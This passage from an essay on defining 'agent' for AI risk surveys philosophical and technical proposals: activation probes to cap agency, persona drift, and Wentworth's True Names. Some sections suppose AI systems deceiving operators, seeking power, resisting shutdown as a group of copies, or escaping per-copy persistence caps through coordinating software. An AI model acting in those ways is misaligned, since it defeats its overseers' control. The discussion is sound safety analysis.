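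Dung defends the account on the grounds that it does not require agents to have evolved or to have brains, gives definite answers for most systems, and allows detailed comparisons between them. He also wants a definition to stay close to established usage unless departing from it brings a proportionate theoretical gain. Kokotajlo would presumably put less weight on established usage. Dung notes that someone could read the project as conceptual engineering and judge the account only by its usefulness, or could take that usefulness as evidence about what agency really is. He remains neutral between the two readings.

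Dung suggests that four of the five dimensions matter for existential risk. A system without goals won't systematically gather power, and one that cannot plan far ahead is unlikely to disempower humanity. If a system depends on people to prompt it or carry out its suggestions, they can stop when they notice something is wrong. But Dung adds that a system with little autonomy or efficacy could still deceive the people it talks to, or find ways to gain more of both. He leaves the role of intentionality open. A system that reflects on its goals might be harder to predict, or less inclined to seek power.

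Some of his ratings are out of date. He gave language models almost no autonomy or efficacy because they waited for prompts and produced only text. If a developer gives the same model a web browser and a timer that starts it every morning, both ratings rise, although nothing inside the model has changed. An inspector would have to rate each product, not just the underlying model. The inspector would also need a rule for comparing profiles, because the account gives no ranking between a system that plans well but cannot act and one that acts freely but plans badly.

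### A quantity for regulators to limit

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want a definition that regulators can attach rules to. They argue that existing tests of AI agents mix up agency with intelligence, because they mostly measure how many tasks an agent completes. They propose three dimensions of agency that they consider independent of intelligence:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision across tasks.
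- *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails.

They would measure these inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, its internal activity. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from these numbers. Earlier researchers had used probes to read, and then to alter, a chatbot's representation of its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Boddy and Joseph suggest training probes on multi-step scenarios, one set for each dimension of agency. A probe also gives a direction in the model's internal activity, and the software can push the activity along it:

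*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the activity at some layer of the network, *v* is the direction, and α is the strength of the push. A controller would adjust α until a second probe measured the level the operator chose on a scale from −1 to 1. This would create an "agency slider" for each dimension. An agent in a power station might have low preference rigidity, little independence and high persistence, whereas a research assistant might have more independence.

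Regulators could then require tests before release, set agency limits for each industry, and ban systems above an overall ceiling. Insurers could charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive settings.

Boddy and Joseph ran no experiments, and they say that the approach still needs testing. As mentioned above, Arghal and colleagues found that editing the activity from which they had decoded a model's map did not reliably change its moves. A probe that measures persistence accurately might likewise be no help in reducing it. It is also doubtful that goal persistence is independent of intelligence, because finding a new strategy after the first one fails takes ability.

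*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured a related property from behaviour by testing whether language models, like people, often stick with a goal after a better one becomes available. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other models ranged from very low to very high persistence. Persistence therefore varies enough to be worth measuring, although sticking with a goal that is no longer the best option is not quite the same as working around obstacles.

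In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options that were equally likely to give a reward. At the least random settings, Gemini 2.5 switched options after about 1 per cent of its losses and GPT-4.1 after about 10 per cent. When the experimenters made Gemini's word choice more random, it switched after 51 per cent. Rigidity did no harm here, because switching could not increase the models' expected reward. But a regulator who wanted to cap rigidity would also have to specify the randomness setting, since whoever deploys the model can change it.

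### Splitting the agent into parts

All the definitions so far describe a single system that has the features of an agent. Another proposal treats those features as separate parts that different systems can supply. The four parts are goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. Each human has all four, which makes it easy to assume that each advanced AI agent will too.

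People already divide up the parts of agency, such as having goals, planning and acting. An executor plans and acts to carry out the wishes of someone who has died. A management consultant studies a firm's situation and recommends a plan, but the goals belong to the client. Google Maps plans a route to a place the driver has chosen. The rules or software that connect the parts are called scaffolding. AI could make many more combinations of these parts practical.

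A designer could try to build a strong planner with no goals of its own, and then inspect the planner separately from whatever acts on its plans. This might be difficult, because a planner that decides what information to gather has to judge what is worth knowing, and that depends on a goal. Training a powerful general planner could also produce goals by accident, and these might distort the plans. Parts that developed together may also work better than parts built separately and then combined, in which case competition would favour undivided agents.

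This approach helps more than the others with assigning responsibility. If an AI travel agent buys the wrong flights, an investigator can ask separately about the goal the customer gave it, the information it had, the plan it made and the payment system that let it spend the money. Different people may have supplied each part. The list is less useful for predicting danger because it leaves out the combination that matters most to Carlsmith, a planner that uses its knowledge of power to pursue an objective.

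### What companies mean by "AI agent"

In the AI industry, an "AI agent" is usually a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps to complete a task. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes such systems as able to change the world, form plans and sub-goals, and evaluate them. A person usually sets the end goal, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go or an engineer tells a coding agent what to build. Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 per cent were exploring or developing AI agents.

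Unlike the other concepts, the industry's is used to tell buyers that a product will do things as well as produce text, and to show engineers roughly how to build it. It covers both an agent that sorts invoices and one that could plan against its operators. It also does not track the properties in Carlsmith's profile. A system that only answers questions, but chooses its answers to promote some objective, is an agentic planner but not an "AI agent". A simple program that uses a language model to check stock levels and email a supplier is an "AI agent", though it may have no strategic awareness.

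There is little evidence about what these products do without a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied agents with no assigned objective. Each model showed its own pattern of activity, and in 18 runs no agent tried to keep going beyond its session. We would expect this of agents with nothing to finish, so it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave halfway through a task.

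### A company and a character

A company is a useful test case for a definition of "agent" because many people already treat companies as agents. The philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on both. He thinks some organised groups meet these conditions, partly because social scientists successfully predict the groups' behaviour by assuming they do.

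Under the adaptation test, a company that changes its prices when its customers change counts as an agent. But the experimenter would see the same change if one manager set every price, so the test does not show that the company is an agent in addition to the manager unless the causal model includes both. Dung's dimension of efficacy is also hard to apply because a company acts only through people, so whether it acts "without someone else's mediation" depends on whether its employees count as part of it. Boddy and Joseph's method does not apply because a company has no internal activity for a probe to read.

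Carlsmith classes corporations and nations as "human" because humans are a central part of them, and because human abilities and values constrain a company in ways that would not constrain one run entirely by machines. He adds that this need not make them harmless. The classification works well for his purpose of assessing a risk from AI, but it leaves borderline cases. Suppose a firm replaces its staff with AI systems, one department at a time, until only the directors are human. At some point it becomes the kind of system his argument is about, but the profile does not specify when.

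The second case is a persona. Suppose a user asks a language model to play Max, a ruthless share trader who will do anything for profit. Assuming that Max wants money may be the best way to predict what the model writes. But the user created Max with a single sentence, and can replace him with a cautious pensioner just as easily.

If the model only writes Max's schemes, it generates plans without evidently pursuing anything, so it does not fit Carlsmith's profile. If a developer connects it to a trading account, it starts carrying out the plans. Carlsmith's standard requires only something close enough to planning to justify the same predictions, so it no longer matters much whether Max's greed is real or a performance, since a convincing performance can also lead the model to break the law.

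The adaptation test asks whether Max would trade differently if the effects of his trades changed. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from a simulated gambling game played by GPT-4.1. When the model played a poor person, its risk-taking barely changed over the game, with a correlation of only 0.032 between the round number and the level of risk. The paper concludes that the initial prompt and the training data largely settled the model's behaviour, and that feedback changed little. This suggests a character more like the rock than the mouse, although a fixed level of risk might be reasonable if the game's odds didn't change. The paper also notes that prompting a model to reflect on its results can lead it to revise its behaviour.

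A persona may not last, either. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites a study of simulated political debates in which models drifted from their assigned characters towards their own default positions. If personas do drift this way, they have low preference rigidity and the model underneath has more. A regulator who tested only one could easily misjudge the other, so it would be safer to test a model in the roles its users are likely to give it.

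### Ten thousand agents or one

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. It shows that solutions to the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time by developing a singularity. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

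Accounts differ over who found the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits "an internal OpenAI system", while Chivers's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

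There were 10,000 agents in the industry's sense, because each was a running copy of a model with its own work to do. Carlsmith's profile better fits the group as a whole. He says that a planner can consist of many interacting parts that do not plan, and that a group of smaller systems may have advanced capability. No copy worked for more than 88 hours, so any planning that connected the parts of the proof may have been spread across many copies. A proof about fluids cannot show whether the group was strategically aware.

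The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* merges two agents into one if they share exactly the same goal, as when a robot wants exactly what a person wants. The paper treats this as a mistake that later work will hopefully correct. Applied to 10,000 copies that all aim at the same proof, the algorithm would report a single agent.

The algorithm could report several agents if the copies had different goals. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common machine learning design in which a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* picks the action with the highest estimate. The actor's goal is to follow the critic's estimates and the critic's goal is to make them accurate, so the algorithm finds two agents. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward. With a coarser set of variables, the actor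 and critic can also be accurately described as one agent that tries to get reward. Similarly, if some copies proposed steps of a proof and others looked for errors, an analyst could correctly describe them as two groups of agents or as one.

Giving copies different roles may not make them think differently, though. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* also cites a finding that groups of language-model agents converge more strongly than groups of people. Agreement among 10,000 copies of one model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 10,000 mathematicians. That weakness did not matter in this case, because OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step.

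Whether we treat each copy or the whole group as the agent affects what we should predict. Suppose that each copy pursues the proof and an operator switches one of them off. That copy has little reason to resist, because the other 9,999 will carry on. Switching off all of them would stop the work, so the argument about self-preservation applies much more strongly to the group. Someone who tested copies one at a time might find no resistance to shutdown and wrongly conclude that the same holds for the group.

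Limits on each copy could fail in the same way. A regulator might cap the goal persistence of every copy, so that each gives up after a few failed attempts. But if the software that coordinates the copies hands each abandoned problem to a new one, the system as a whole will persist for as long as someone pays for the computers. Boddy and Joseph's probes would measure low persistence in every copy and miss the system's persistence, because it comes from the coordinating software.

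Dung's account can at least describe the situation, since an inspector can profile a copy and the group separately. Splitting agency into parts also covers the people involved. OpenAI's staff chose the goal, the copies did the mathematics, and the software connecting the copies assigned their work. This division would help settle who deserves credit, and who should answer for it if a similar system did harm. It also answers the complaint that talk of AI agency shifts blame away from companies, because it includes the company's own decisions.

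## Whether to keep, split or drop the old words

Researchers who define a concept also have to name it, and most of those described so far gave an old word a new meaning. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, call whatever passes their test an "agent". A network that no longer learns fails the test when taken by itself, although companies sell such networks as agents. A familiar word helps readers see roughly what a definition is about, but they may still draw conclusions that fit only the old meaning. To avoid this, researchers can split the word into several narrower terms or stop using it.

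### Changing the subject

The best-known objection to redefining words comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who raised it in 1963 against Carnap's explication. Strawson accepted that exact concepts are useful in science. But he argued that people puzzled by an everyday concept such as freedom want to understand that concept, and that giving them a more exact one instead is "to change the subject". He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

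Some definitions of "goal" invite the same complaint. Suppose someone asks whether AI systems will ever have goals of their own, and a researcher replies that an agent in a small grid scored 37.8 for heading towards the goal area. The score may be correct, but the researcher hasn't answered the question.

A common reply, which Haslanger also gives, is that redefining a term doesn't change the subject if the concept keeps its function. If people ask which AI systems are agents because they want to know which ones might work against them, a definition that picks out those systems more reliably still addresses their question, even if it classifies some cases in surprising ways.

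This reply works only in part for "agent", because the word has several functions. Carlsmith's profile can still be used to explain danger, but not to assign responsibility. A forecaster would say that Carlsmith is still talking about agents, but a customer who wants to know whether to blame the AI travel agent or the company behind it could fairly say that Carlsmith has changed the subject.

Belleri (2021) finds the appeal to function inadequate, along with Cappelen's view that people can keep discussing the same topic while the meaning of their words changes. Her own answer depends on whether an inquiry starts out as "semantically conservative", so that nobody may change what the words mean, or "semantically progressive", so that they may. Strawson's objection is fair against someone who brings a new meaning into a conservative inquiry, but has much less force in a progressive one. McPherson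 and Plunkett (2024) likewise think that the importance of staying on topic varies with the context, though there are limits. If everyone agreed to use "justice" to mean shoes, they would be talking about shoes, not justice. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, philosophers still have no fully satisfactory answer to Strawson's objection.

Much alignment research is progressive in Belleri's sense. Kokotajlo, for example, openly preferred a definition that makes sense of the risk arguments over one that fits intuitions. Public debate about AI is mostly conservative, since people who ask whether a chatbot is an agent usually mean the word as they already understand it. Problems are most likely when someone carries a result from one debate to the other without mentioning that the word's meaning has changed.

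### An argument that changes meaning halfway

Consider this argument:

1. Agents try to gain more money and computer access than their current task requires.
2. The program that our firm bought to sort invoices is an agent.
3. Therefore, this program will try to gain more money and computer access than sorting invoices requires.

The first premise is plausible, if at all, for systems that pursue goals across situations, because money and access help with almost any goal. The second premise is true if "agent" has its industry meaning, a language model that uses tools over many steps.

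The premises are that every system that pursues goals across situations tries to gain more than its task requires, and that the program is a model that uses tools over many steps. It does not follow that the program tries to gain more than its task requires, because a model may use tools over many steps without pursuing goals across situations.

If "agent" means *P* throughout, the second premise needs evidence. The firm could block the program's usual route to a file, or give it different work, and see whether it keeps steering towards the same end. If "agent" means *T* throughout, the first premise becomes the claim that every model that uses tools over many steps tries to gain extra access. A program that opens each invoice, copies the total into a spreadsheet and stops is a counterexample. Someone could also add the premise that *T* ⊆ *P*. That premise may become more accurate as companies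 train models on longer and more varied tasks, but it is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

The conclusion might be true of this program, but the argument gives no reason to believe it. This mistake can happen even if no one person confuses the two meanings. A researcher may write the first premise in a paper, a salesperson may write the second in a brochure, and a journalist who trusts them both may draw the conclusion. If the researcher had written "systems that pursue goals across situations" and the salesperson "a model that uses tools", the journalist would probably have noticed that the premises were about different things.

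### Turner's case against suggestive names

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who proved theorems about when systems seek power, thinks such mistakes are common in his field. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he repeats computer scientist Drew McDermott's complaint about early AI programs. Programmers would name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believe they had made some progress towards building understanding. McDermott advised them to name it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

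Turner lists about twenty terms that he thinks mislead people in the same way, among them "optimal", "power-seeking" and "outer optimizer". Two of his examples show how:

- *Reward.* In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network. The word suggests something that the network wants, so people expect trained systems to chase reward. Turner says that this reverses the causality: reward shapes the network, and the network probably won't pursue it.
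- *Agent.* People call a trained network an agent largely because they trained it with an algorithm from the family called reinforcement learning. The word implies that the network has a will, which nobody has shown.

Turner does not expect everyone to stop using these words, since people need some of them to communicate. He recommends replacing them at least in private thought, for example by thinking "reinforcement" instead of "reward". He says the words misled him too, and estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". He also makes the much stronger claim that much of the case for accident risk from AI depends on subtle word games.

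Several commenters accepted the complaint about words but not the stronger claim. One proposed testing an argument by replacing the suspicious word and seeing whether the argument still works. The invoice argument clearly fails this test. The commenter tried it on an argument by Ajeya Cotra about the goals that training might produce, replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement", and thought the argument still worked perfectly well. Turner disagreed, saying that without the word it is harder to justify favouring particular guesses about an AI system's long-term goals. They did not settle the matter, but the test narrowed their disagreement from a whole vocabulary to one inference.

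Another commenter wanted people to criticise arguments instead of words. By "expectation" they mean a weighted average, not the anticipation of a conscious mind, and they did not want to prove this every time. They argued that if someone's terminology leads to a wrong conclusion, a critic can unpack the terms and point to the mistake. Turner answered that he generally does wait for a mistake in reasoning before criticising a word, but finds such mistakes everywhere. He added that misleading words are especially harmful to new researchers, who have not yet learned which associations to ignore.

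One commenter objects to Turner's remedy because people who try to unpack a term such as "optimization pressure" usually produce a definition that doesn't match their own use of it, even when that use is coherent. The commenter prefers to ask for a typical example. Someone who says that unbounded optimization "wants to take over the world" might offer an AI system built to make as many left shoes as possible, which could make more shoes with any resources it hasn't yet used. A critic can then question a specific step, such as whether anything like current AI would want shoes in that way. This is easier to follow than an argument full of long replacement phrases, but the reader of an article can't ask for an example and has to invent one.

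The reply most relevant to designing definitions is that nobody yet knows what "agency" means in a satisfyingly general way. We could replace the question "Is this system a tool or an agent?" with "Did someone train it by reinforcement learning?" The new question is precise, but it is about something else, and people might stop looking for an answer to the original. This resembles Strawson's objection that replacing an ordinary concept with a precise one changes the subject. It is a reason to keep the vague word as a name for an unsolved problem, but not to rely on it in the premises of an argument.

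In one exchange in the comments, dropping the word made it clear that the two sides disagreed about more than terminology. A participant argued that we will eventually have AI systems that are more or less goal-directed optimizers, so the theory of such systems is worth studying. Turner renamed the theory "worldview-421 speculation" and separated two claims. He believes that people will have AI systems that act autonomously to achieve tasks, but not that these systems will have the specific internal structure that classic alignment theory assumes. The other participant defended the second claim, replying that competition may push people to build such optimizers, and that a mind able to revise itself might settle into that form.

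### Dirty concepts

In *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses*, Nora Ammann looks at how a word can bring in assumptions from another field. She draws on the philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin's talk about research on working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind for a short time. Gomez-Lavin accuses cognitive scientists of "philosophical laundering" because they link working memory, often without saying so, to loaded ideas such as volition and agency. If working memory requires volition, the concept covers nearly all of thinking and can no longer explain much as a distinct mechanism. Many papers use the loaded concept in the abstract and introduction but measure something much narrower in the methods section.

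Ammann's main example in alignment is "agency". Researchers sometimes use the word as in reinforcement learning, sometimes as in biology and evolutionary theory, and sometimes as in psychology or the philosophy of mind. The last two senses may already be dirty concepts in their own fields. For example, an organism has to keep itself alive, so a reader with the biological sense in mind may assume that an AI agent will try to survive. An argument for that conclusion would then seem stronger than it is, because the reader had already assumed the conclusion.

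Gomez-Lavin rejects giving up these words and proposes what he calls "productive pessimism". Researchers would accept that people use a term in many ways, collect the working definitions from many articles, and track them in a map. Ammann thinks alignment research could do this for "agency", and also for "optimization", "planning", "deception" and "values". One reader suggested that researchers spell out which implications of a term they rely on, or cite a document that does, as engineers do with the numbered standards documents for the internet. Another pointed out that "ontology", Ammann's word for the map, is itself ambiguous.

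A map would help a careful researcher check whether two papers are about the same thing. It wouldn't stop the journalist in the invoice example, who has no reason to look anything up. It also wouldn't settle which definition to use for a given job, since it would only record what people have meant.

### Whether anyone can change a meaning

Anyone who wants to keep "agent" and improve its meaning faces the *implementation problem*, the worry that conceptual engineers cannot put their proposals into effect. Cappelen holds that a word's meaning depends on things such as what experts think, how people have used the word since it was introduced, and what the world is like. Koch and colleagues report his view that these factors are too messy for us to grasp and "are not within our control". If he is right, a researcher cannot change what "agent" means just by announcing a new definition.

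The history of "mesa-optimizer" suggests that Cappelen is at least partly right. Hubinger and colleagues defined the term, but its meaning still drifted within a few years. If the inventors of a word cannot control its meaning, they have little chance of controlling the meaning of a word as common as "agent".

Steffen Koch is more hopeful about groups. He argues that speakers have "collective long-range control", because if enough of them use a word as if it had a new meaning, it will eventually acquire that meaning. But this takes time and requires a community that agrees on the new use, and alignment researchers do not agree on one for any of the three words.

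Mark Pinder avoids the problem by looking at smaller cases. He imagines a soccer pundit who uses "statistician" for a fan who never plays but watches every match and knows all the figures and rules. The pundit then claims that most referees are statisticians but that former players make better referees. We don't need a theory of meaning to see that this redefinition has succeeded, because the listeners understand the claim, even though the word keeps its usual meaning elsewhere.

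Critics may be right that introducing a technical term in this way is too ordinary to count as a new philosophical method, but an inspector only needs a term that works. Jennifer Nado thinks that even if we learned for certain that the word "marriage" could only ever refer to a man and a woman, people who want same-sex couples to be classed with other married couples would rightly keep persuading others to class them together. Likewise, a regulator needs inspectors to put the same systems on the same list, and can succeed at this whatever "agent" means in ordinary English.

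Pinder's solution works only if the audience has heard the definition. A listener who tunes in late would think the pundit was insulting people with degrees in statistics. Research papers have the same problem, because summaries, headlines and search results often repeat a paper's claims without its definitions. So a local definition of "agent" is safer in an inspection manual, where every reader has the definition to hand, than in the title of a paper.

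### Generic words and specific terms

Van de Poel treats specific concepts as open to design and generic concepts as mostly not. Generic concepts, such as freedom, responsibility, nature and agency, appear in many practices, serve many purposes, and belong to ordinary people as well as experts. A specific concept serves a limited purpose in a particular practice. The difference is one of degree, so "democratic control" is more specific than "control" but more generic than "democratic electoral control".

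Van de Poel gives four reasons why generic concepts resist design. They have no single function by which to judge a proposal. They are tied to other concepts, so changing "agency" also affects "responsibility" and "autonomy". Their meanings are largely tacit and beyond any designer's control. Proposals to change them are likely to be controversial, and it is unclear who has the authority to make them. He does not claim that any one of these reasons makes design impossible, but he thinks that together they make a strong case.

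His best example of a way around the difficulty is brain death. After the invention of the mechanical ventilator in the 1950s, doctors could keep a patient's heart beating when the brain had stopped working. They had to decide how to treat such patients and whether they could take their organs for transplant, since taking organs from the living was illegal and immoral. The question seemed to require a new definition of death. When anaesthetists put it to Pope Pius XII in 1957, he referred it back to the medical profession. The Harvard committee that later took it up introduced a new concept, brain death, for use with comatose patients, without trying to work out what death is. Doctors soon adopted the concept widely, but people who read the report as a redefinition of death itself were much less enthusiastic.

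Alignment researchers could treat "agency" as the committee treated death, leaving the word alone and coining a term for each test or rule. Boddy and Joseph's "preference rigidity" is a good candidate because its only purpose is to let regulators limit a measurable property of a model. If experiments show that the definition is faulty, researchers can change it without changing what lawyers mean by an agent or what philosophers mean by free action. If a rule limited "agency" instead, a company's lawyers could argue about the word's other meanings.

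Nado has suggested that we might be better off with only concepts made for specific purposes, because a concept that serves many purposes is likely to serve none of them well. Van de Poel agrees that specific concepts are useful but considers generic ones indispensable. People can apply generic concepts to new situations and use them to make new specific concepts. Generic concepts also reveal connections between practices, such as controlling a car and controlling a government. Someone who reads that a model scores 0.4 for preference rigidity might not know why the score matters until they learn that preference rigidity is related to agency.

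Van de Poel wonders in a footnote whether the concept that computer scientists need for artificial agents should even include the word "agency". A new word would reduce equivocation but lose the connection to "agency". A reasonable compromise is to use "agent" to introduce a subject and a specific term in the premises of an argument, the instructions for a test or the text of a rule. People would also have to keep the specific term's meaning from broadening. Van de Poel notes that specific concepts can become more generic as people take them into new contexts, which seems to have happened to "mesa-optimizer".

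### "Super Intelligence" by order

In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not the wording of statutes. The order defines Super Intelligence as what existing law calls artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

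Unlike the Harvard committee, which kept the old word and created a new concept, the order changed only the word. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that agencies need not change documents they have already issued and have no deadline for adopting the new term. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey sees a terminology problem for companies that have to follow federal rules, although the legal definitions are the same for now.

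The White House justified the change by the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. By that reasoning, the new name is meant to convey how impressive AI is, not to distinguish one system from another. McDermott's warning about UNDERSTAND applies here too. The linguist Tony Thorne asked two chatbots which name they preferred. ChatGPT's answer, which he reprints in *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), includes the point that the new term can make a prediction sound like a description of the present.

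The name also already had a meaning in the AI industry, where "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. About two months after Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the industry's sense, this would forbid something that companies are trying to build, but in the order's sense it would also forbid a program that recommends films. Someone could also argue that experts fear losing control of superintelligence, that the Department of Energy funds Super Intelligence, and that the department is therefore funding what experts fear. This has the same flaw as the invoice argument, except that an official document supplies one of the two meanings.

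Agencies have mostly complied, but not thoroughly. Giella found that, by early December, a State Department page described a programme as an effort on Super Intelligence but then used "AI" four times, and that half of the twelve projects in a Department of Energy announcement still included "AI". The governor of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for advanced language models that have reached or are close to superintelligence, which would keep the two concepts separate.

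This fits Cappelen's view better than it may seem. A president can decide what federal employees write, and a reader who knows the order will understand them, as Pinder's listeners understood the pundit. Outside the government, people have kept using both words much as before. Koch would want to wait several years before drawing a conclusion, since millions of official pages might eventually change what the public means by the words.

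The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress passed a definition limited to the most capable systems, "Super Intelligence" would have a narrower meaning in the statute than in every federal document written since September. Inspectors would have to check a document's date to know which systems it covers.

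## Designing concepts compared with discovering them

Many researchers who try to define agency think they are describing a part of the world that already has its own structure, rather than designing a concept. Alex Altair takes this view in *Agent foundations*, an essay about the field of the same name, which studies what agents are. Altair says that the axioms of pure mathematics need not reflect anything real, whereas agent foundations studies a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical methods. A critic replied that experiments are there to make sure such mathematics matches something real.

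The disagreement affects how researchers should spend their time. If agency has a hidden structure, a researcher might do well to spend years looking for it without considering applications, but otherwise those years may produce a theory that nobody can use.

### Deconfusion

In a 2018 update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares described deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

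His main example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but by twenty Soares no longer was, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. Cantor compared the sizes of two collections by pairing off their members. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, every old item moves down eight places, and you can still pair the new list with the old one, place by place. Nothing in this method defines "subtract infinity", so the proof that 8 equals 0 fails at that step.

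Soares also mentions Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism through intuitions he could pass on only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines of mathematics. Archimedes could solve calculus problems some two thousand years before anyone could teach calculus as a method. In each case, other people could build on the intuition quickly once someone had made it exact.

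Soares thinks "optimization" and "aiming" have not reached that stage. It is hard to say what it means to reason about the world and not just about a Go board, and Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness raises the same difficulty. Reasoning about the world can't require correct physics, since ancient hunters who believed in forest spirits could do it. Soares could not explain why their picture of the forest counts as a model of reality and a chessboard does not.

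All of Soares's examples are successes, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. Chemists once had strong intuitions about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, but no one could later make those intuitions exact because phlogiston does not exist. Cantor's case also involved a choice between exact measures, neither of which is the one true meaning of "how many". By his method, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Density, which measures how thinly numbers are spread, makes the even numbers half of the whole numbers.

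### True Names

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* gives a reason to think that rough concepts are not enough for alignment. One of his examples is a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight, and it made heavy lumps of steel. The story illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in for something valuable stops being a good one once someone optimizes for it.

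Suppose people label an AI system's actions as good or bad and train it to take the good ones. The labels record which actions look good to the labellers. Those actions usually are good, but a powerful system might find some that look very good and achieve nothing. The system might also learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but many humans use contraception to avoid having children.

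Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that every measure fails eventually. Suppose engineers build a secure device that leaks a radio signal, and they make sure the leak has zero correlation with the secret signals inside. An eavesdropper may still learn something from the leak. For example, let the secret *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak be *Y* = *X*². The correlation is zero, because a high *Y* goes with *X* = 1 as often as with *X* = −1. But an eavesdropper who sees that *Y* is 0 knows that *X* is 0.

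Mutual information, a measure that Claude Shannon introduced, does better. It is the number of bits you save when you tell someone *X* if they already know *Y*:

- bits needed without *Y*: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58
- bits needed with *Y*: none when *Y* = 0 and one when *Y* = 1, which averages 0.67
- mutual information: 1.58 − 0.67 ≈ 0.92

If the mutual information between the leak and the secret is zero, no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the secret by analyzing the leak. Wentworth calls a mathematical definition that holds up under this kind of pressure a True Name.

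He thinks alignment needs several True Names. With one for human values, or for something that could stand in for them, developers could train a system on what they want instead of on what looks good. With True Names for "optimizer" and "goal", they could inspect a trained system for an internal optimizer with the wrong goal. These concepts depend on others, including world models, abstraction and counterfactuals, so the search keeps expanding to more concepts.

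Wentworth admits that people sometimes solve such problems without exact definitions. Markets and reputation produced good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. But people also repeatedly got markets and secret codes disastrously wrong, and without the theory they could not tell in advance which attempts would fail.

Readers objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If you flip two fair coins three times each and happen to get the same sequence, the sample suggests a connection that does not exist. Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm. Suppose a proxy *v* never differs from the true value *u* by more than ε. Let *x* be the option that scores highest on the proxy, and *y* the option that is really best. Then

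*u*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*x*) − ε ≥ *v*(*y*) − ε ≥ *u*(*y*) − 2ε

so someone who optimizes for the proxy loses at most 2ε. The nail factory did much worse because the number of nails was a good guide only among ordinary nails, and the factory moved far away from those. What matters is whether a definition still works in unfamiliar cases, not whether it is perfectly accurate in familiar ones.

Another reader pointed out that a definition of information protects engineers against clever uses of the leaks they know about, but not against leaks they have missed, such as vibrations from the electronics. A True Name for "goal" would have the same limitation, since inspectors would know what to look for in a network but could still look in the wrong place.

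### Ad hoc definitions

In an earlier essay against *ad hoc* mathematical definitions, Wentworth had suggested a way to recognise a True Name before testing it for decades. People adopt *ad hoc* definitions because they have a few sensible properties, although many other definitions have the same ones. Correlation, for example, is zero when two variables are independent, which seems right for a measure of information. But if you raise the number *e* to the power of each variable and correlate the results, you get a different measure that is also zero in those cases, so the argument supports both measures equally.

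Shannon's argument about saved bits leaves almost no freedom in choosing a definition. Wentworth credits Adam Shimi with comparing this kind of work to solving equations, where the intuitive requirements are the equations and the definition is the solution. If exactly one definition meets the requirements, any other property we expect must either hold for that definition or come from a mistaken intuition. If many definitions meet them, we have little reason to trust the one we chose.

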